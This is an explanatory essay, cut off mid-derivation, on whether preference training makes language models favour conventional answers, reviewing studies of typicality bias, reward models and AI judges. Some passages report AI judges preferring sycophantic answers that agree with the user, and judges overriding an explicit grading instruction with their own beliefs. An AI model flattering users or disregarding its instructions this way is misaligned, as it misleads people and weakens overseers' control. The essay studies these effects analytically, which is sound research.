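# Does training on human preferences make language models conform to what evaluators expect?

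## What is the claim, and how does preference training work?

Preference training is a family of methods that use judgments about which of two answers is better to turn a language model into an assistant. It starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers first teach this model to answer questions. They then generate pairs of answers and show each pair to an evaluator, who picks the better one. The evaluator may be a paid worker, a user or another language model. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable and answers like the rejected ones less probable.

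According to one account, preference training teaches models to restate established positions. An evaluator comparing two answers already has some idea of what a good one looks like. An answer that departs from the accepted view has to overcome that expectation, and the evaluator often lacks the time or knowledge to tell whether the departure is justified. Unexpected answers therefore lose more comparisons than they should, and over many thousands of comparisons the model learns to favor expected ones.

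Suppose a user asks a model for its best judgment on whether free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Most professional philosophers think it is, a view called compatibilism. A well-known argument against this view is that if determinism is true, everything a person does follows from the laws of nature and events before that person's birth. Nobody controls those laws or events, so nobody controls what follows from them, including their own actions. The model produces two drafts. One presents compatibilism as the leading view, sketches the usual defence and notes that the debate continues. The other defends the argument against compatibilism, answers the usual defence with an objection the evaluator has never seen, and concludes that compatibilism is false. The second draft may be better philosophy, but an evaluator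 with five minutes and no training in the subject can quickly see that the first is respectable and would have to work to see that the second is too.

In this claim, "more than it should" refers to a preference for the expected answer even when the other answer is as good or better. An evaluator who prefers the consensus answer because it is more likely to be right is doing the job properly, since accepted views are usually accepted for good reasons.

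### From base model to assistant

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the classic version of the pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from the base model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

A base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, and a direct answer is only one plausible continuation. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

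Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write such answers, then trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using some 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in a pair need not be correct, only better than the alternative. An original answer can therefore lose even if no one thinks it is bad.

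The comparisons were then used to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how evaluators would score the answer. Next, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to score higher. Together, these two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

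Ouyang and colleagues thought their own instructions might have made InstructGPT hedge unnecessarily. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. They had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected that the contractors had come to favour answers that hedge and that the reward model had learned this preference. They did not measure this. If they were right, it fits the larger claim, because the model learned to hedge even when the question didn't call for it, after evaluators had favoured hedging.

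### The mathematics of the objective

The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical formula for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it like this:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, and r(x, y) is the reward, a number for how good evaluators find answer y to prompt x. The left side is the probability that an evaluator prefers y₁ to y₂, which depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, evaluators prefer each answer half the time. If the reward for y₁ is higher by 0.2, they prefer y₁ about 55% of the time, and if it is higher by 1, about 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding the values of r that make the recorded choices most probable.

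The formula doesn't represent why an evaluator chose one answer over another. If people pick familiar answers slightly more often than their quality warrants, the fitted reward for those answers will be slightly too high, and that excess will then be indistinguishable from reward for quality.

The language model could now simply maximise r, but the reward model is reliable only for text resembling what evaluators actually compared. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its starting point. The objective is to choose the probabilities π that maximise, on average over prompts,

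average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the model before this stage began. The average runs over answers drawn from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same answers: zero if the two models behave identically, and larger the further they part. The weight β sets the price of parting. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward.

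This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of those products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

To see why, we can write the quantity inside the average as r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)). If we call the right-hand side of the solution q(y | x), taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log(q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for r cancels the π₀ terms, so for each prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals q.

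Dividing the solution for one answer by the solution for another removes Z(x):

π(y₁ | x) / π(y₂ | x) = (π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)) · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β)

If evaluators are indifferent between a conventional and an unconventional answer, the exponential in this equation equals one and training leaves the answers' relative frequency unchanged. So, at least in the ideal case, preference training narrows a model only if the rewards differ, and the effect of that difference depends on β. Because the old probability is a multiplier, an answer that the starting model almost never gives needs a very large reward to become common. The starting model is normally the one that comes out of SFT, so whatever SFT has made rare stays rare unless the reward strongly favors it.

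Rafailov and colleagues say the KL penalty preserves the diversity of answers and keeps the model's outputs in the range where the reward model is accurate. The standard objective therefore already includes a term that works against the narrowing the claim predicts. How well it works depends on the penalty's weight, β, and on how close real training comes to the ideal solution.

### Other sources of reward

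Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same target without a reward model. They rearranged the solution to express the reward through the model's own probabilities, as β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a loss that developers can compute directly from pairs. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one. DPO uses the evaluators' choices just as RLHF does, so a bias in those choices enters training too.

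Sometimes the evaluator is an AI judge, a language model that compares the answers in place of a person, often using a written list of criteria. This is cheap, but it may replace human evaluators' expectations with different ones. Sycophantic answers agree with a view because the user holds it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), AI judges preferred such answers roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Evidence about human evaluators therefore does not necessarily apply to models trained with AI judges.

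With a verifiable reward, a program judges the answer instead of a person. It runs unit tests or checks a proof, and the answer passes or fails. A bizarre proof gets the same reward as a textbook one if it is valid. Nobody has such a program for the question of free will, or for most questions on which the accepted view might be wrong in an interesting way.

Developers now combine all of these. Lambert describes how the recipes have changed. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for SFT, then preference pairs, then a small run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the pairs in its preference mixture. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, developers used large-scale training on verifiable rewards near the start and added preference reward models at the end, alongside more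 reasoning problems. For several 2026 models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Moonshot's Kimi K3, developers used a newer procedure in which they trained a set of specialist models and then trained one final model to match them. Preferences that shaped a specialist can therefore reach the final model indirectly.

The developers of the most complex models, including the best-known assistants, have not released full details of their training. Lambert notes that outsiders don't know the balance of human and AI judgments used to train the latest ones. If such an assistant turns out to be conventional, we can't tell from its behaviour alone which stage of training made it so.

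### Conforming to what?

"What evaluators expect" can mean at least four things, which could lead to different answers in the free will example. A model might conform to typical text and write the balanced encyclopedia paragraph that most resembles other writing on the subject. It might conform to the user's opinion and say the minority argument has merit once the user mentions believing it. It might conform to the majority of evaluators, who have no training in philosophy and could hold any view of free will. Or it might conform to expert consensus and defend compatibilism.

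These targets can conflict, and developers sometimes use preference training to favor one over another. Rafailov and colleagues describe a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that faithfully reproduced human text would assert it about half the time, but developers want the model never to assert it. Evaluators who know the facts push the model away from typical text and towards what experts say, while those who share the misconception reinforce it.

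Evidence about one target is therefore weak evidence about another. On the user's opinion, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred answers in three human datasets were only slightly more validating on average, and that evaluators in one of the datasets often penalised validation. The majority view among evaluators depends on who the evaluators are. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that most comparisons were judged by only one contractor to save money. They also reported that the contractors were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favoured the opinions of some social groups over those of others.

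One study of expert opinion comes close to the example. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt used seven language models to stand in for 277 professional philosophers whose actual views they had. The models systematically understated how much the philosophers disagree. This result concerns how models portray a profession, not which arguments the models would themselves defend, but understating the size of a minority is at least one of the symptoms.

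### Variety and originality

Much of the discussion also confuses variety with originality. Variety is how much a model's answers differ when it is asked the same question many times, while originality is how far a single answer departs from what people have already said or already accept. A model that gives the same startling argument every time is original but not varied, and one that picks at random among ten textbook positions is varied but not original.

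A developer may even want low variety. Suppose a model assigns a statement 80% probability. A base model imitating a mixed population might output "yes" in eight of ten samples and "no" in the other two. An assistant should answer "probably" in all ten, which is less varied but a better answer each time.

A loss of variety can keep users from seeing original answers. If a model gives an unusual line of argument 2% of the time, a user who asks fifty times will more likely than not see it at least once. If training cuts that rate to 0.01%, the user almost certainly won't see it in fifty tries. To know whether a loss of variety has removed original answers, researchers have to look at which answers disappeared.

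Measurements often skip that step. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, a blog post about choosing models for such work, points out that the usual diversity scores measure words and phrasings, so a low score could mean either that a model has fewer ideas or that it words the same ideas in fewer ways. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* also distinguishes diversity of wording from diversity of concepts. *The One-Word Census* (2026) sampled each one-word answer eight times from 105 models so that it could report how much a model agrees with other models separately from how much it agrees with itself.

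### Where the idea came from

In November 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The term "mode collapse" already referred to image generators' failure of producing the same few kinds of picture over and over. The post compared text-davinci-002, an OpenAI assistant model, with the older base model davinci, and described a similar failure in text-davinci-002.

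Davinci gave varied responses to the question "are bugs real?". The assistant model, text-davinci-002, nearly always replied that there is no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on each successive word. When janus changed the reply partway through and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same closing sentence, that it is up to the individual to decide. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely, did not restore the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and the output became incoherent at 1.9.

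The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". After learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, janus changed the title, added a correction at the top and published a separate notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Comments beneath the notice relay OpenAI's later account that it made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. By that account, OpenAI did use RLHF on the successor, text-davinci-003.

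The correction removes the evidence for blaming reinforcement learning in particular, but it does less damage to the general claim, because training only on the outputs with top marks is also a way of training on evaluators' preferences. If contractors gave full marks to the expected answer, the model would learn to give that answer by imitation. Some of those outputs may also have come from models that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, told a commenter that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few samples, if any, from base models.

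A follow-up post in 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, ran some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003. The answers no longer concentrated on 97, and across four prompts the base model's output was not consistently more varied. The post suggests that the KL penalty may have protected the RLHF model. But four prompts about random numbers cannot settle much, and commenters objected that the test measured the wrong thing. One found that text-davinci-003 kept writing the same cheerful kind of poem far more persistently than its predecessor. The same commenter recalled a story from the original post about an OpenAI model that developers had accidentally over-trained to produce positive sentiment, until every story it wrote ended at a wedding party. Such a model may look quite varied word by word even though its stories all end the same way.

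The first explanation is still repeated even though it has been corrected. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, calls a severe loss of diversity a side effect of preference learning. It adds that models without RLHF can become just as narrow by imitating ChatGPT's output. The philosopher Armin Schulz, in *AI's growing threat to challenging ideas*, argues that language models reproduce the average output of human writers, and that this is enough to incline them towards the conventional without any preference training. If he is right, the tendency is already present in the base model, and evaluators' preferences explain little of it.

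### Five predictions

If preference training does make models conform, five things should be true.

1. Evaluators favour the expected answer. Between two answers of equal quality they should choose the more familiar one more than half the time, a tendency researchers call typicality bias.
2. Optimisation enlarges that preference. A lean of a few percentage points among evaluators should become a much stronger habit in the model. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes this possibility for a single turn of phrase, which even a slight preference among raters could make habitual.
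3. The change appears at the preference stage. Base models and SFT models should be markedly less conventional than the same models after preference training. Schulz's account implies otherwise, and *The One-Word Census* places most of the movement towards other models' answers at SFT.
4. Changing the reward reverses it. If developers pay for unusual answers of good quality, or correct for the evaluators' lean, such answers should return without a collapse in accuracy.
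5. Deployed models show it. On questions where a good argument exists against the accepted view, the assistants people actually use should side with the accepted view more often than the arguments warrant.

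## Do evaluators mark down answers they did not expect?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether people rate familiar text more highly than its quality deserves. They used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored answers one at a time for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. The more familiar answer was rated more helpful in more than half of the pairs. The rate should have been about half if evaluators cared only about quality and the correctness score captured it.

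Zhang and colleagues used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to measure how familiar each answer was. Each model reads the prompt and then the answer, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each token of the answer before reading it. The average of the logarithms of those probabilities is the answer's log-likelihood per token. Stock phrases in their usual order score higher than odd turns of phrase.

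They then assumed that the reward evaluators give an answer has two parts plus noise:

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α · log π_base(y | x) + ε(x)

Here u is how useful the answer really is, π_base is the probability the base model gives it, and α is the weight evaluators put on typicality. If α is zero, typicality makes no difference. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. If the answers are also equally useful, u cancels too, and the Bradley–Terry formula reduces to

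log(P(y₁ ≻ y₂) / P(y₂ ≻ y₁)) = α · (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, which Zhang and colleagues averaged per token when they fitted the formula to the ratings.

They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, so this is very unlikely to be chance. A gap of 1 in ℓ means that one answer's tokens are on average about 2.7 times as probable as the other's, and with α at 0.57 the more typical answer would then win about 64% of the time. Most pairs are closer than that. At a gap of one standard deviation the more typical answer wins about 59% of the time. (Zhang and colleagues give a larger-sounding figure of 17 to 19 percentage points, but that is the whole swing from one standard deviation below the rival to one above it.)

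They also fitted the weight to all 28,283 pairs in the dataset, adjusting for differences in correctness, and it fell to between 0.46 and 0.49. But likelihoods differ more between the answers in the full set, so a gap of one standard deviation now gave the more typical answer about a 64% chance of being preferred.

Zhang and colleagues' checks on other datasets are weaker evidence. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and counted how often a base model assigned the preferred answer a higher probability. Across five base models, the rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. The rates seem to be lowest for a dataset of human-judged summaries, where the lowest is hard to distinguish from 50% with 2,500 pairs. They didn't match the pairs on correctness, so the preferred answers may have been more probable simply because they were better. The preferences in one of the four datasets,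 UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so they aren't evidence about human taste.

### Is it really familiarity?

Two answers can be equally correct while one is much clearer, and the clearer one will often be more probable too. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when they tried to make pairs of short stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They first told a model to write something improbable, but the stories came out slightly more predictable, if anything. Raising the sampling temperature made the stories less predictable, but one was incoherent: a river that appears on a map turned out not to have existed for centuries. They also picked the less predictable stories out of an ordinary batch, but some of those were incoherent too, including one in which an inherited debt turns into a thriving business.

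The two researchers read eight of these pairs without knowing which story was which, and they preferred the more predictable story in six. This is a very small sample, and they had chosen four of the pairs to be extreme. Still, an evaluator who prefers the more predictable story in pairs like these is often right. Some of Zhang and colleagues' α could also come from evaluators rightly preferring more coherent answers, because a correctness score doesn't measure coherence.

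Part of α could also be a preference for length, if raters find longer answers more helpful. A model predicts the first few tokens of a text badly because it has little context, and in a short text those tokens make up more of the average. Nik Khah and Bahreini noticed this when a one-word story, "Silence", was scored as extremely improbable. They fixed it by showing the model the prompt first, which Zhang and colleagues' formula also does, but later tokens still have more context than early ones. HelpSteer also contains ratings of coherence and verbosity, and it would be useful to include them in the estimate.

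The estimate may also be too low. If familiar wording makes an answer seem true, raters will already have given familiar answers higher correctness scores, so matching on correctness removes part of the bias that Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure.

Despite these objections, an effect of this size across thousands of pairs probably reflects some real preference for familiar text.

 But a preference for familiar wording is different from a preference for familiar opinions, and the larger claim is about opinions.

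Suppose a 400-token answer on free will is written in ordinary textbook prose and is surprising only in its verdict. If the base model assigns "compatibilism is false" one-twentieth the probability of "compatibilism is true" at that point, the verdict lowers the average log-likelihood per token by less than 0.01. With α at 0.57, the conventional answer would win about 50.1% of the time. An answer with a new line of argument throughout would be penalized more, but even a gap of 0.1 per token gives the conventional answer only about 51.4%. The measured bias, taken at face value, therefore has little effect on an unpopular conclusion in conventional prose. Evaluators may well mark down such a conclusion for other reasons, which a measure of average word probability would mostly miss.

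### Evidence about ideas

Zhang and colleagues expected a typicality bias because of several older findings in psychology. One is the mere-exposure effect, which is people's tendency to like things more just because they have met them before. Another concerns processing fluency, the ease with which someone takes in text. Text that is easy to take in tends to seem truer and better. These findings are consistent with a preference for familiar wording, but we can't infer much from them about how an evaluator will treat an unfamiliar argument in clear prose.

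Schema congruity theory is more relevant to opinions. A schema is a person's existing mental model of a subject, and Zhang and colleagues interpret the theory as predicting that people accept information less critically when it fits their schema. But one of the works they cite, Meyers-Levy and Tybout's *Schema Congruity as a Basis for Product Evaluation* (1989), found that people rated new products most highly when the products departed moderately from what they expected, and lower when the products fitted perfectly or departed a long way. If evaluators judge arguments in the same way, they should rate a small departure from the standard view highly and mark down a radical one.

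For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned expert evaluators to proposals. Across 2,130 evaluations, the evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Because the assignment was random, we can't attribute the lower scores to novel proposals happening to go to harsher reviewers.

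These evaluators were experts, so a contractor with five minutes and no training seems unlikely to be better at recognising a good new idea. But a proposal is a plan for work nobody has done yet, and a novel plan may be more likely to fail. Nobody knows what the right scores were, so the study can't show that the evaluators penalised novelty too much. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, whereas a simple liking for the familiar would predict higher ones. Perhaps people who know a field well see more of the problems.

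### Reward models

A reward model trained on evaluators' choices may learn something other than what the evaluators cared about. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Depending on the model, that meant roughly 128,000 or 256,000 answers. The reward models overvalued common words, which closely resembles the mere-exposure effect. This was only a tendency, as one small model's favourites included not just "love" and "wonder" but also "felicity" and "sonder", a recent coinage that few people use. The ten models also differed greatly from one another, despite similar training.

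We can't learn much about arguments from one-word answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which supplied the earlier figures on AI judges and sycophancy, used full answers and changed one feature at a time. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, meaning many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. A language model rewrote an answer to add more of a feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's preferences with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

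The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, while random choices would conflict about half the time. On vagueness and jargon, the models conflicted with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The researchers built the comparisons to expose particular weaknesses, so the 39.4% figure shouldn't be read as an error rate on ordinary answers.

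Vagueness matters most for the claim about conformity. In their example, the vague answer about exercise says it "supports health, and enhances well-being", which nobody could object to. The researchers suggest that such statements aren't penalized because they are hard to prove wrong. A survey of the free will debate that takes no position has the same advantage over an argument with a specific premise that someone can attack. But a vague answer isn't necessarily conventional, and the accepted view can be stated in specific terms.

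A simple preference for familiar language doesn't explain the result for jargon. "Hemodynamic homeostasis" is an unfamiliar way to talk about blood pressure, but reward models favored such jargon more than people did. They may have learned to reward signs of expertise. In the data used to train them, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers had any. Across all five features, the amount of the feature in the controlled pairs correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so the reward models tended to favor features that people slightly disfavored.

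### When people disagree

People often disagree about which answers to open-ended questions are better, although everything above treats "the human preference" as a single thing. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 31,250 human judgments on answers to 50 open-ended prompts from its Infinity-Chat dataset. Twenty-five people judged each item, either scoring a single answer from 1 to 5 (750 answers) or saying which of two answers was better and how strongly they preferred it (500 pairs). They disagreed a lot, and on some pairs their choices were split nearly evenly among all the options.

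Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human judgment with the scores of six reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score for an answer was the probability it gave that answer. All three kinds of score matched human judgments less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

Some of this drop would happen even with a perfectly good evaluator. Keeping only answers of similar quality leaves less variation to track, which by itself lowers correlations. When people disagree, their average is also a noisier target. The experiment also doesn't show which way the reward models err, so they might favour the unusual answer as often as the usual one.

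Jiang and colleagues argue that current reward models often give different scores to answers that people on average like equally, and any such difference shifts the trained model towards the higher-scoring answer. If reward models favour familiar answers in these cases, training will remove unusual answers that people liked just as much. Nobody has shown from the Infinity-Chat ratings that reward models do this.

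### Do AI judges like predictable text?

The evidence is more direct for AI judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, in which AI judges gave higher scores than human raters did to text the judges could easily predict, regardless of who wrote it. A model's own writing is easy for it to predict, so a model that seems to prefer its own answers may be favoring predictable text.

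Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar effect among related models. They had judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) make 9,312 comparisons of answers written by models from the same four families. No judge saw its own answers. An answer got about 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the others, and the difference remained after they adjusted for quality using human labels. Judges could also predict text from their own family much more easily. Adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%.

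Awuni and colleagues present this result as descriptive, not causal. Models of the same family could share other preferences that correlate with predictability. The effect of predictability was also fairly small. An advantage of one standard deviation raised the odds of support by about 15%, compared with more than 40% in the HelpSteer ratings. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison. In particular, more than half of the judges' verdicts flipped when the answers changed places, and Awuni and colleagues counted those as ties, which would hide some of any real preference.

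AI judges' taste in text doesn't seem to be very specific to each model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that they share a strong preference for text written by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. It also cites work by Chen, Wei and colleagues on tasks with checkable answers, where strong judges' preference for their own answers was mostly justified because those answers were right.

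If preference training gives judges a taste for predictable stories, that taste should grow during training. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had the model from each stage of training choose the better story in each of 200 pairs written by the other family. OLMo-2's base model already leaned slightly towards the more predictable story, by around two percentage points on an average pair, and training barely changed this. Zephyr's judges leaned slightly the other way, if at all. The data are still consistent with training increasing the preference for predictable stories by up to about five points on the pairs that differed most. The study used ten prompts, two small model families and only very short fiction, so it can't rule out a stronger effect in larger judges, but it is evidence against the idea that preference training creates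 the taste.

Asking judges about creativity instead didn't help. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was "more creative", Zephyr's SFT model chose a story with its words in random order over the original 87% of the time. Every other trained judge also failed this check, although all the trained judges passed when asked which story was "better".

### Correct but unconventional answers

The best test would compare an unusual answer that is right with a familiar one that is wrong. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) does this with pictures. In one example, the prompt describes an animal by a pond, with just one small branch behind it. The picture that matches the prompt shows a cockroach. The other shows a cat, which is a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. The benchmark also has pairs with objects, and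 pairs with people in which the wrong picture fits a social stereotype.

Here is how often different evaluators chose the correct picture in Roy and colleagues' test:

| Evaluator | Animals | People | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 as AI judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| ImageReward (trained on human preferences) | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| HPSv2 (trained on human preferences) | 25% | 38% | 38% |
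| PickScore (trained on human preferences) | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| CLIPScore (not trained on preferences) | 25% | 28% | 32% |

An evaluator that couldn't count branches and had no preference between cats and cockroaches would score about 50%, so GPT-5's results could simply reflect difficulty in seeing the relevant detail. Scores well below 50% suggest a bias towards the typical picture. PickScore and HPSv2 both show this bias, but so does CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches a text and involves no preference training. The bias may come from what is common in the original training data. People, whose preferences are supposed to cause the bias, mostly chose correctly, although they had a simple prompt to check each picture against.

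The nearest experiment on text uses false answers. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to mark the candidate by the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that followed its instructions would accept a candidate that matched the new reference, even if the judge's own answer was different. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% after random swaps, mostly because judges rejected candidates that matched the new reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's own answer.

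So a judge's beliefs can override even an explicit instruction about which answer to accept. This weakness may be disappearing in strong judges, though. The newer GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, and a Qwen model that reasons before answering did far better than a similar model that doesn't. The judge was also refusing to accept something false, and a judge that does this won't necessarily resist true answers it didn't expect.

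Marking students' proofs tests this question more directly, because a proof can be both unusual and valid. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that a language model sometimes gave lower marks to students whose approach differed a lot from the instructor's solution. The paper does not count how many of these unusual proofs were fully correct. The model also marked more harshly in general and required students to spell out more of their reasoning.

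Studies of peer review suggest something similar. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared human reviews of 1,441 machine-learning papers with reviews by GPT-5-mini. The human reviewers put more emphasis on novelty and clarity, and the model put more on rigour and implementation. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites other studies in which models ranked technical soundness above novelty and may have penalised innovative work. An evaluator that ignores novelty without penalising it can still favour familiar arguments. A new argument usually has more minor flaws than one that people have refined for decades, so it will tend to lose if those flaws count against it and it gets no credit for novelty.

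No published experiment seems to have given evaluators two sound written answers, one conventional and one unconventional, and measured which they prefer. This would be easiest to do in mathematics, where a proof checker could confirm that a standard proof and an unusual one are both valid. A researcher could then match the proofs for length and clarity before showing them to people, reward models and AI judges. The experiment would be harder to run on a question like free will, because specialists would first have to agree that the unconventional answer was at least as good as the conventional one, and they may share the expectations being tested.

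## How can training turn a slight preference into a strong one?

When two equally correct answers in HelpSteer differed in typicality by one standard deviation, raters preferred the more typical one about 59% of the time. A model that copied this split would still give the less typical answer about four times in ten, which is too often to count as conformity. For training to make models conform to what evaluators expect, it has to make the preference stronger than it was among the raters.

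Training can turn a slight preference into a strong one because the ideal solution divides the difference in reward between two answers by β before exponentiating it. Suppose evaluators prefer one answer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. With β at 1, the ideal solution multiplies that answer's odds against the other by about 1.2. With β at 0.1 it multiplies them by 7.4, and with β at 0.01 by almost 500 million. The usual choices of β are between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

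All these numbers apply only when rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

### Typical answers become more typical

To work out what a typicality bias would do to a model, Zhang and colleagues put their reward formula, usefulness u plus α times log base probability, into the ideal solution. If training also starts from that base model, we can write π₀ for both, and the exponential becomes

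exp(r(x, y) / β) = exp(u(x, y) / β) · π₀(y | x)^(α/β)

The solution already contains one factor of π₀. Multiplying the two together gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(x, y) / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Training therefore raises the old probabilities to a power greater than one whenever α is positive. This is called sharpening, and it resembles sampling at a lower temperature, except that it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens.

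If α/β = 2, the power is 3. If two equally good answers have starting probabilities of 60% and 40%, cubing these gives 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to 77% and 23%. The effect is much larger when there are many alternatives. If the starting model gives one answer 10% of the time and each of ninety equally good answers 1% of the time, the first answer rises to 92%.

Usefulness still affects the result, and Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as a tie-breaker. The rarer an answer is in the starting model, the more useful it has to be to become as likely as the conventional one. With α/β still at 2 and β at 0.1, the less common answer in the 60/40 case needs a usefulness advantage of 0.12, enough for evaluators to choose it 53% of the time based on usefulness alone. If the starting model gives the unusual answer once for every 99 conventional ones, that answer needs an advantage of about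 1.4, which corresponds to 80%. Without typicality bias, it would still need about 0.46, or 61%, because it started out so rare.

The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimates of α (0.57 and 0.65) come from averages per token, so they can't be put directly into the formula for long answers. Doing so with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 would imply that training raises probabilities to the power 6.7. If evaluators respond to the average, the power for an answer of L tokens is instead 1 + α/(βL), which is only about 1.014 for 400 tokens with the same α and β.

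Even so, at a typicality gap of one standard deviation, with β at 0.1, the 59% preference multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by about 38. But the effect depends heavily on what makes an answer atypical. In the earlier free will example, an unpopular verdict in ordinary prose lowered the average log-probability by less than 0.01 per token, which would raise the odds of the conventional verdict by less than 6%. If evaluators responded to the answer's total log-probability instead of the per-token average, with the same α, the odds against a verdict one-twentieth as probable would be multiplied by about 26 million. We can't determine from the per-token estimates which of the two evaluators respond to. Taken literally, the estimates imply that sharpening explains stock phrasing well but conventional conclusions poorly.

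### Small majorities become large ones

Training can also enlarge a preference that has nothing to do with typicality. Suppose a fraction p of evaluators prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward that fits this split is log(p / (1 − p)). Substituting it into the solution gives

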